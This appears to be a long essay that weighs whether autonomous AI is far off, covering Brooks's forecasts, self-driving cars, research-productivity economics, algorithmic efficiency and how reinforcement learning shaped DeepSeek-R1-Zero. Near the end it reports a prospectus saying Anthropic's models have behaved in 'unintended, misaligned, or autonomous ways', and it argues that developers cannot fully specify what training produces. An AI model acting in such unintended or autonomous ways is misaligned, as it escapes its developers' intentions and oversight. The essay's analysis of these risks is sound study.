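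Cyc is strong evidence that people underestimate how much common sense there is to write down. In 2018 Brooks illustrated the problem with test questions from Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Ordinary chatbots now answer such questions easily, although they still make odd mistakes. Their developers did not write the answers down one at a time, so Lenat's figure of 2,000 person-years measures the effort required by a method that the field has mostly abandoned.

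### Cars without drivers

Self-driving cars are the sceptic's best recent example. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that steered itself on a freeway outside Munich. Twenty years later, a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, persuaded people that such cars might be practical. Brooks first rode in one in 2012, in a car from the Google project that became Waymo.

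Around 2017, executives began to promise driverless cars within a few years. Brooks keeps a list of twenty such forecasts. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true by January 2026.

Waymo now sells rides with nobody in the driver's seat. It operated in five American cities in 2025 and planned to double that number in 2026. But people still help the cars. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The company had designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but at some signals they sent staff a request to confirm the safest choice. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. In May 2026 Waymo pulled back from driving on freeways after several safety incidents.

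Self-driving cars took nearly forty years to go from a freeway demonstration to a taxi service in a handful of cities. Unlike a demonstration, which has to work only once, a taxi has to handle whatever happens in the street, and each further rare event takes more work. This history supports the effort argument for machines that act in the physical world and can kill someone by mistake. It gives less support for systems that can fail with little harm and try again, such as programs that write other programs.

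### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks deserves credit for publishing forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong, which sceptics seldom do. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In most of them he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a given year. The table lists some of the predictions that are relevant to autonomous machines.

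| Prediction of January 2018 | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks counts large language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | Demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home | Demonstration no earlier than 2026 | Brooks knows of no demonstration |
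| A robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | In use no earlier than 2028 | None near deployment |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | No earlier than 2028 | Ten cities expected by the end of 2026 |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in a restricted area | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo looks much like this; Brooks objects that remote staff help |
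| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |

Brooks concluded in January 2026 that his predictions had held up "pretty well", and that overall he had been a little too optimistic. In July, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he gave final grades to seven predictions whose dates had not yet passed. He marked six "no earlier than" predictions correct. He admitted he had been optimistic in the seventh, which was that tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026.

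A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 is correct if it happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. Most of the exciting products that companies announce arrive late or not at all, so anyone who gives "no earlier than" dates for a list of them will score well without knowing much about any one of them. Brooks knows this, and he expects to eventually check off his remaining dates for people on Mars as "having been not wrong".

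His treatment of taxis is harder to accept. Many passengers would say that Waymo met his description by 2025, seven years before he thought it possible. He replies that in 2018 everyone meant cars that drive themselves, not cars that sometimes need help from a person at a screen. The distinction is reasonable, because the cost of those people matters a great deal to the business. But he is grading his own prediction, and a neutral judge might well have marked it wrong. In fairness, he counted services with remote help when he graded the prediction about fifty cities, which made that prediction easier to prove wrong.

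He may have judged himself too harshly on conversation. He said in January 2026 that a coherent agent would need some form of episodic memory that language models lack. But commercial chatbots have stored notes from earlier conversations since 2024, which is at least part of what he asked for in 2018.

Brooks's forecasts have held up much better for robots than for software. Robot hands, and machines that can climb a stranger's front steps or lift an old person out of bed, remain as hard to build as he said, or harder. But in 2017 he supported his doubts about self-improving AI by observing that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first course, which was fair at the time. By January 2026 he was praising the "rapid evolution" of coding assistants. He called this real progress in a high-impact but narrow field, though it was progress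 in the same skill whose absence he had cited as evidence that the singularity was far off.

In the same essay he used the worm *C. elegans* to show how far off brain simulation is. Hundreds of people had worked for thirty years on its 302 neurons, and a project to simulate the worm was not yet halfway there. At that pace, simulating a human brain, with its 100 billion neurons, would take centuries. Nobody has done it yet, but developers built language models without simulating a brain, so the estimate may be right but irrelevant to when capable AI arrives.

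Brooks has also given longer forecasts, which depend more on analogy. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, he suspects that human-level AI "will take hundreds of years". He notes that physicists took 99 years to detect the gravitational waves Einstein had predicted in 1916, even though Rainer Weiss had sketched a successful method by 1967. He also cites controlled fusion, which has seemed forty years away for more than sixty years, and chemistry, which took millennia to develop. These examples show that some problems take a very long time, but not that AI is one of them. He could also have chosen nuclear fission, which went from a laboratory discovery to a bomb in under seven years.

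Another of his forecasts already looks doubtful. In 2018 he was "supremely confident" that an AI program would take more than fifty years to fulfil the degree requirements at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, because a program had beaten the institute's undergraduates at calculus in 1961 and little had followed from it. The degree includes a swimming test, and nobody can formally settle the forecast before 2068. But language models now do well in written examinations across mathematics, physics and programming, and it would be surprising if no program could meet the academic requirements by then.

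Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would appear no earlier than 2023 and that somebody would already have published papers about it. Both predictions turned out to be right, and the key paper on language models dates from June 2017. He says that he was lucky with the year and had no idea what the thing would be. So someone who knows the usual speed of research well, as Brooks does, may still not know which capability will arrive next.

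### Etzioni's canaries

In *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* (2020), Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed warning signs for human-level AI rather than a date. He called them canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas. He thought that after one appeared, people would still have ample time to prepare before human-level AI arrived. He argued that success at games such as Go was not a canary, because people had framed the problem and designed the solution. He said that humans did nearly all of the work in machine learning.

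One of his canaries was the automatic formulation of learning problems. Traditionally, people have decided what a model should learn, gathered the data and chosen how to measure success. AI agents can now do some of this, and AI companies say their models write much of the code that goes into new models. People still set the research priorities. The claim that people do nearly all of the work was a good description in 2020, but it no longer fits the leading companies.

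Etzioni's other canaries included self-driving cars and AI doctors. The cars work in parts of some cities, with remote human help. Language models have matched or beaten physicians on written diagnostic cases, but no AI has general responsibility for patients. Whether any of these milestones has been reached depends on how much human help Etzioni would allow, and he did not give a threshold.

Etzioni's canaries were still a good idea. By naming them, he told readers what would change his mind, while someone who says only that AI is hard can keep saying it whatever happens. Etzioni's assurance that there will be ample time after the warning is weaker, because it needs some estimate of the time between the warning and the event, and the effort AI has taken so far doesn't provide one. If agents take over much of the work of formulating problems, that time may be shorter than it was in the past,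 because the work would no longer wait for people.

### What chosen cases cannot show

Selected stories can easily make either side look foolish. Suppose a historian collected a thousand forecasts that some invention was too hard to arrive within twenty years, and 950 came true. The other fifty would still provide enough embarrassing quotations for a book, and the 950 correct forecasts would be too dull to include. People tend to forget correct forecasts, such as editorials predicting that a particular perpetual-motion machine would not work.

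Stories about AI have the opposite bias. Journalists liked to write about researchers who promised thinking machines within a decade when those predictions failed, and people forgot their more cautious colleagues. Measuring how often forecasts based on difficulty fail would require a list of them compiled before anyone knew the results, with dates and definitions, and graded by someone other than the forecasters.

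Brooks's list meets the first requirement but not the last. It also contains fewer independent tests than it appears to, because several of his predictions about cars depend on the same technology and will all come true together if it is late. The executives' eighteen failures have the same problem, since they are more like one large mistake that eighteen people made at the same time.

Flight refutes the rule that whatever has defeated clever, well-funded people for years must be far away, and the bomb refutes the rule that nobody will pay for an enormous project. Turing's estimate and Cyc refute the opposite rule, that a problem will be solved once people have put in the labour an expert thought sufficient. These counterexamples don't give a probability, but together they give reason to be less certain of any date, early or late, that someone has derived from effort alone.

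All of the successes in these stories were also deliberate. The Wrights were trying to fly, and the Manhattan Project was set up to build a bomb. These cases bear on the conclusion that autonomous AI is far off, but someone defending the conclusion that it won't arise by accident could accept them all.

### What forecasters expect now

In his 2018 lecture, Brooks cited surveys with median estimates of 2040 for AGI and 2060 for superintelligence, and he called both very optimistic. Later surveys have moved in both directions, and the dates depend heavily on the question asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. In the same team's survey a year earlier, that date was 2060. When asked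 instead about machines that could fully automate every occupation, the 2023 respondents gave a date of 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions sound almost alike.

The Forecasting Research Institute published newer forecasts in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey of its panel in April and May. The survey defined AGI as a system better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. If half of the experts' 80% chance falls before 2050, their overall chance of AGI by then is closer to 40% than 50%.

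Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and update forecasts, gives much earlier dates. In late July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a version of the Turing test, do well in a school examination and learn an old video game, among other things. The second forecast adds a longer and more hostile test of conversation and the ability to control a robot that assembles a model car from instructions. A machine might do all of this and still be worse than a good lawyer, so the dates from Metaculus and the institute's panel could both be right.

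None of these groups has a track record of forecasting AGI, since it has not happened. On nearer-term questions, experts have tended to be too cautious. The same institute said in 2026 that recent results on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to move the later dates somewhat earlier. But passing a benchmark is usually easier than doing a job, as the history of self-driving cars illustrates, so it is unclear how far to move them.

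In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will bring change slowly. They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into useful products, and both of these from the adoption of those products across society. Adoption can go only as fast as people, firms and laws can change. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take a similar time to transform the economy. Brooks similarly concludes from his own experience that software typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and that reshaping the world's economy takes more than fifty.

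Their case is stronger than an argument based on the labour behind each advance, because it would still hold after a sudden breakthrough in the laboratory. However, it concerns when the wider economy will adopt autonomous AI, not when AI systems will first act alone. Hospitals and power companies may take decades to let AI systems act without supervision, and they would be wise to move slowly. The companies that develop the systems let them act alone much sooner, if only to test them, and slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection against what a system does during a test.

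## How much research effort progress takes

The second premise of the effort argument is that future advances will each take at least as much effort as past ones. Economists have tested a similar claim in other industries, using records of research spending rather than engineers' memories of hard work.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers who produce it. Suppose that a hundred researchers make a battery 10% better each year. If it later takes two hundred to keep up the same 10%, research productivity has halved. The definition can also be written as

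growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

so progress can stay steady while research gets harder, provided that the number of researchers rises fast enough.

Companies rarely publish how many researchers they have, so Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. The measure includes spending on laboratory equipment as well as people, and a less talented researcher who earns half as much as another counts half as much.

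### Chips, corn and cancer

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, while chip density kept growing by about 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

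The multiple depends on which spending counts. It drops to 8, which is still a steep rise, if each company's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. It jumps to 352 if the sample includes only Intel and AMD, but that is not a sensible measure of the industry, because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the research spending in 1971.

Other fields show the same pattern.

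| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields (research on seeds only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| New drugs approved in the United States | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Deaths from heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| The whole American economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold |

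Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the listed companies in their sample. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund found that it fell outside the United States too.

Research productivity sometimes rose. Cotton research became slightly more productive if the measure includes research on pesticides and herbicides. Cancer research became more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then less productive. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Ideas in a young field can get easier to find before they get harder, and nobody can be sure which stage AI has reached.

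Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the research, objects to the word "harder". About 25 doublings since the early 1970s have made chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling will add as many transistors as all the previous ones combined, so it should be expected to take more people. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, saying a more accurate title would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The objection makes little difference to the effort argument, because companies had to hire the extra people whatever the change is called.

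Bloom and colleagues also estimate how quickly research gets harder as a field advances. Write A for the level that the field has reached, such as the density of chips, S for the number of researchers, and α for a constant. Then

growth rate of A = α · A^(−β) · S

To keep growing at the same rate after A doubles, the field needs 2^β times as many researchers. For the economy as a whole, β is about 3.4, so each doubling of productivity multiplies the number of researchers needed by more than ten. For chips, β is only about 0.2, so each doubling needed about 14% more researchers than the one before. Over 21 or 22 doublings, that compounds to roughly 18 times as many researchers.

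Chip research got harder more slowly than almost any other research in the study. Its productivity still fell quickly because companies put many more people on it. Bloom and colleagues think companies did this because computers are useful for nearly everything, which made better chips worth the rising cost.

Chips kept improving after 1971 even as research became eighteen times harder, so a correct forecast of the difficulty would not have shown that progress was about to stop. Much of that improvement depended on a growing workforce. If the workforce had stayed at its 1971 size, the equation gives about ten doublings by 2014 instead of about 22. Chips would then have been roughly a thousand times as dense as in 1971, rather than several million times. How well the effort argument forecasts AI therefore depends on how fast companies add research effort, as well as on how hard the work is.

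### People, chips and scores

AI companies have been increasing their research effort very fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to figures from its stock market listing filing reported in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Its staff therefore multiplied by about 2.7 a year. OpenAI planned to expand from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized in People Matters' *OpenAI to grow workforce by nearly 80% in 2026* (2026). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects two earlier estimates, both of which found that staff numbers at leading AI companies multiplied by two to three a year.

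Many of these people do no research. In the year covered by *AI lab job postings*, from the research organization Epoch AI, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's vacancies and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI warns that even its counts of total staff are not directly comparable between companies. As its *AI companies* explains, a lawyer at OpenAI counts as staff of an AI company, while a lawyer who does the same job for Google may not. Counting researchers across the whole field would be harder still, because the people counting would have to decide whether a bank's statistician who adapts a chatbot for customer complaints is an AI researcher.

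Compute has grown faster than staff. The amount used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported.

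Much of that money pays for serving customers rather than for research. But research still takes far more compute than the final training of released models. That training used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while about 90% went to experiments and other work that never went directly into a product.

Working out how much research effort progress takes also requires a measure of progress. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so the index can compare two models that never took the same test. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates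 that the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

The index rises by a roughly fixed number of points each time training compute multiplies by a fixed amount, so a steady rise in the index resembles steady percentage growth in chip density. If staff at the leading companies doubled or tripled every year while the index rose at a constant rate, research productivity fell by between a half and two thirds a year, compared with 6.8% a year for chips.

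The comparison is rough, so it is weaker evidence for the effort argument than it looks. Total staff grew partly because the companies hired salespeople. Competing companies also keep their methods secret, so several teams may be working separately on the same discovery. And the index has no natural unit, so an extra point near the top might represent more progress than one near the bottom, in which case a steady rise in the index would hide accelerating progress. The calculation does support the sceptic in one way, since the leading companies needed very rapid growth in people and chips to keep up a constant pace on this measure.

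### How much compute the same result takes

Researchers' ideas and larger computers both contribute to a model's score, and their effects are hard to separate. The usual approach is to estimate algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. An analyst picks a level, finds the model that reached it with the least compute in each year, and measures how quickly that amount fell. For example, the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

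Another method estimates efficiency by subtraction. The analyst works out how much extra compute alone should have improved models, and credits the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Economists measure technological progress in much the same way. In both cases, the weakness is that the remainder also includes every error in the other figures and any source of improvement the analyst forgot.

Published estimates differ widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. They used models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns and does research on the dangers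 of AI, estimated a fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

The two estimates measure different things. MIRI drew a line through the models that were most economical with training compute when they were released, and its figure includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. The figure also reflects how little compute later developers need to match an existing result, which is usually easier than achieving it first.

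A participant in the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that its estimate was too high. Developers may tune later models to do well on well-known benchmarks, or the test questions may have leaked into the training data. Later models are also more likely to reason at length before they answer. Such a model can score well after less training because it uses more compute on each question, so part of the apparent saving may be compute that has moved from training to answering. The author replied that reasoning is itself an algorithmic advance, like a better network design. Both points have merit, but a measure that includes reasoning should also count the compute that reasoning uses.

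Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that software is improving very fast, perhaps tenfold a year or more, but says the estimates rest on few observations and "dubious statistical assumptions". Relaxing some of those assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

The Capabilities Index provides a crude check on the estimates of efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues find that a model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute multiplies by e (about 2.72), or 15 points when it multiplies by ten. A gain of 14 or 15 points a year is therefore equivalent to using about nine or ten times as much compute. Growth in training compute of four or five times a year would explain most of that and leave about a twofold gain from efficiency, which fits the low estimates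 better than the high ones. But bigger models also tend to be newer, so the 6.5 points may already include some of the benefit of better methods, and efficiency could contribute more than this suggests.

The disagreement affects how plausible it is that somebody could build a dangerous machine in their backyard. Suppose a company trains a model with $100 million of compute and chip prices stay the same. Two years later, matching the model would cost about $11 million if efficiency improves threefold a year, but only about $28,000 if it improves sixtyfold. At the higher rate, a hobbyist could soon afford to match a model that only a large company could recently have trained. But the hobbyist would be copying an existing model, while Brooks's man in the backyard was the first to build his machine.

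The rate at which efficiency improves also affects estimates of how quickly AI research is getting harder. In the equation from Bloom and colleagues, β equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of whatever that effort improves. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort at AI companies triples every year. If efficiency also triples every year, β is 1, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the effort that the next one takes. If efficiency improves sixtyfold a year, β is about 0.27, nearly as low as for chips. At the slowest rate in their collection, 1.5-fold a year for small models, β is about 2.7, closer to the figure for the whole economy. The public data are not enough to tell whether AI research resembles one of the easiest fields to keep improving or one of the harder ones.

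### Many small ideas or a few that need scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether progress in pre-training consists of thousands of small improvements, such as a 2% gain that takes an engineer a year. They removed recent improvements from a modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. In small models, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in compute efficiency, while earlier work had estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

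They then trained models of several sizes and found much of what was missing. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. Its advantage was modest in small models and grew with compute. Most later refinements saved about the same percentage of compute at any size. Another change that mattered more at large scale was a correction, published in 2022, to how developers divided compute between making a model larger and training it on more text.

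If this is right, most researchers' labour is a poor guide to where the progress came from. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer. Their idea probably improved efficiency more than years of refinements by thousands of others, although much of its value appeared only after companies had paid for enormous training runs. This is a problem both for the view that each advance will take about as much labour as the last and for the view that clever software will make large computers unnecessary.

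A simple model from Cunningham and colleagues makes the second difficulty precise. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the training compute and C the resulting capability, and suppose that

C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms raise C only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, further ideas don't raise C until somebody buys more chips. The real relationship is surely less abrupt, but the model is meant to show an extreme case.

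History gives it some support. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review and some small tests by a team at the University of Chicago. The team found that researchers needed a great deal of compute to develop and confirm the largest advances, and could not have worked them out on small models first.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for this history. Compute was growing fast, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that would work well on the next, larger machine and little reason to look for ones that suited a small one. If compute stopped growing, they might find methods that need less compute, which nobody has looked for so far. We can't tell from past discoveries whether they would, because researchers have never worked for long without expecting more compute.

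### Whether compute can replace researchers

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If tractors become cheaper, a farmer can buy more and employ fewer labourers, so the elasticity is high. If buses become cheaper, a bus company still needs a driver for each one, so the elasticity is close to zero. Formally, the elasticity is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when the ratio of their prices changes by 1%.

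The number makes an enormous difference to forecasts. Let L be the researchers, E the compute for their experiments and R the resulting research, and suppose that the two inputs start at the same level and carry equal weight:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

If a company multiplies its compute by a hundred and keeps the same researchers, its research output rises about 35-fold with an elasticity of 2.58 and tenfold with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, output does not quite double, however much compute the company adds. With an elasticity of zero, it does not rise.

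I chose 2.58 because Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from how AI companies' budgets responded to changing prices. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies spent a smaller share of their budgets on wages, which implies that they were substituting compute for people.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the exercise, counting experiments on models close to the largest of the day instead of total compute. Those models grow every year, so each experiment became more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as if they could not make do with more people and fewer experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but the margin of error easily includes zero, which would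 mean that the companies could not replace experiments with people at all.

The same budgets therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether researchers must test their ideas on very large models. Researchers often train a series of small models and extrapolate, which works well for improvements that save the same percentage of compute at every size. But the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests that this method would have undervalued the Transformer. For the largest advances, I think the lower estimate is closer, though neither is precise enough to support a forecast. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

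Other economists have mostly assumed a value for the elasticity. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses an elasticity of 1 between compute and scientists and checks how much its results depend on that choice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides AI research into many tasks and assumes an elasticity between 0 and 1 among them, so the tasks nobody has sped up hold back the rest. It leaves experiments' compute needs to future work but notes that a shortage of compute could hold up progress.

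The usual effort argument has a problem whether or not compute can replace researchers. If it can, part of the effort comes from chip factories and power stations, and an estimate in researcher-years leaves out much of what companies can buy. If it can't, people remain essential, as the argument requires, but hiring more of them would achieve little without more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues propose a better experiment, which would randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and compute and measure how much each team achieves. They admit that this would be expensive, and also suggest asking research managers what they would gain from twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

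### How much effort remains

Growth at these rates can't continue for long. If Anthropic's compute spending, currently about $40 billion a year, kept quadrupling annually, it would exceed the output of the world economy, now about $118 trillion a year, within six years. At its present growth rate, the company's staff would pass 100 million in ten years. Opposition from local residents and others led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a 2025 essay, calls it plausible that the companies will run into serious economic limits before 2033.

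Defenders of the view that autonomous AI is far off can use this as evidence. If AI has advanced steadily only because its inputs grew explosively, progress will probably slow when that growth slows. Bloom and colleagues expect the same of whole economies, which must keep increasing their research effort to grow at a constant rate.

Even if growth slowed, a great deal of research would still get done. When effort triples every year, each year's work is about twice that of all the earlier years combined. If the companies stopped growing tomorrow but kept their present staff and computers, they would match all their past research effort in about eleven months. That work would probably bring smaller gains, since researchers have already found the easier ideas, but it might still be enough if only a little remains to be done.

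Nobody knows how much work remains, and records of staff, spending and scores don't include an estimate. No score on the Capabilities Index marks the point at which a system could run its own affairs for a year. Systems might gain that ability after another 15 points, or it might be something the benchmarks don't test.

Spending is also poor evidence that builders get only what they intend. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing. The first risk the prospectus describes is that Anthropic's models have behaved "in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and may do so again. Although lawyers routinely list hypothetical dangers in such documents, this one partly describes past behavior.

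## What engineers design and what training produces

The no-accident conclusion holds only if builders decide the important properties of what they build. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, gives enough detail to check how much the developers decided. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is a convenient case because its developers added very little after the basic training. The table shows what they specified and what they left open.

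| Part | What engineers specify | What training settles |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The order in which the network multiplies and adds its numbers, with 671 billion parameters | The value of every parameter |
| Data | 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books | Which patterns in the text the model picks up |
| Objective | Predict the next token | How to predict it |
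| Reward | Points for a correct final answer in the required format | The steps that lead to the answer |
| Tools | None for R1-Zero; for an agent, a list of commands and a program that runs them | When to use a command, and for what |

The parameters start with random values, so at first the network produces gibberish. At each point in the text, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its error is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The error is about 0.7 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. For each parameter, a program works out whether a slightly higher value would have raised or lowered the error, then shifts the parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this through the whole text.

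That formula contains nothing about grammar, chess or the boiling point of water. A model learns these things to the extent that they help it predict text. After training, the engineers can print any of the 671 billion parameters, but they can't tell from these values what the model will do in a new situation, so they mostly find out by trying it.

Bentley's account, in which people invent a separate algorithm for each skill, leaves out everything in the table's right-hand column. So does Verdicchio's claim that a chess-playing robot would protect itself only if somebody gave it instructions to do so. Developers have more influence than the table suggests, because they test a model and retrain it when they dislike the result, but they can correct only the problems they notice.

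### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that exploit growing amounts of compute end up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 did it by searching through enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to write down how people understand chess. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, in programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

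Sutton thought researchers kept making this mistake because a typical project lasts only a few years. Over that time compute seems fixed, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. This works for a while and is satisfying. Then progress levels off, and the hand-built parts make it harder to use the bigger computers that have since become available.

Brooks replied within a week in an essay, "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that the networks that recognize images work well partly because people built in the rule that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another corner of the picture. In his view, human ingenuity had moved into the design of the networks. Sutton had already allowed for this example, since he wrote that modern vision systems keep that rule and a few like it. The economist Brad DeLong accepts the lesson but asks which problems it applies to (DeLong (2025),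 in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, reprints the essay with his comment). His question is a good one because a program can learn Go by losing a million games overnight, but a program learning to nurse patients would do great harm if it failed that often.

If Sutton is right, the labour that went into chess rules or Cyc's hand-written common sense is a poor guide to how much labour remains. This only partly weakens the case for a distant date, because somebody still has to build the computers. Sutton's lesson is a stronger objection to the expectation that builders will intend what they get. He considered the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advised researchers to stop trying to put them in by hand. Developers who take that advice will know how they trained a model but much less about what is in it.

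### Reasoning that nobody wrote out

After pre-training, most developers fine-tune a language model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. For a reasoning model, these usually include problems with solutions that people worked out step by step. DeepSeek left this stage out of R1-Zero because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could find. They went straight to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, such as competition mathematics.

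A short template told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts, and a program gave each attempt a reward r. Training then used the attempt's advantage, which compares it with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts earn one point for a correct answer and the others earn nothing. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, or more than five million attempts.

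On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average human competitor's score. The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, as the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. In one algebra problem it stopped partway through, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment", and started again from the original equation. The researchers had written nothing about checking or starting again into the reward program.

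DeepSeek's researchers described these habits as emerging by themselves, which slightly overstates what happened. Their template asked for reasoning, and the pre-training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, along with many answers from OpenAI's models that other people had posted online. The formula also shows why the starting point matters. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem, so reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally.

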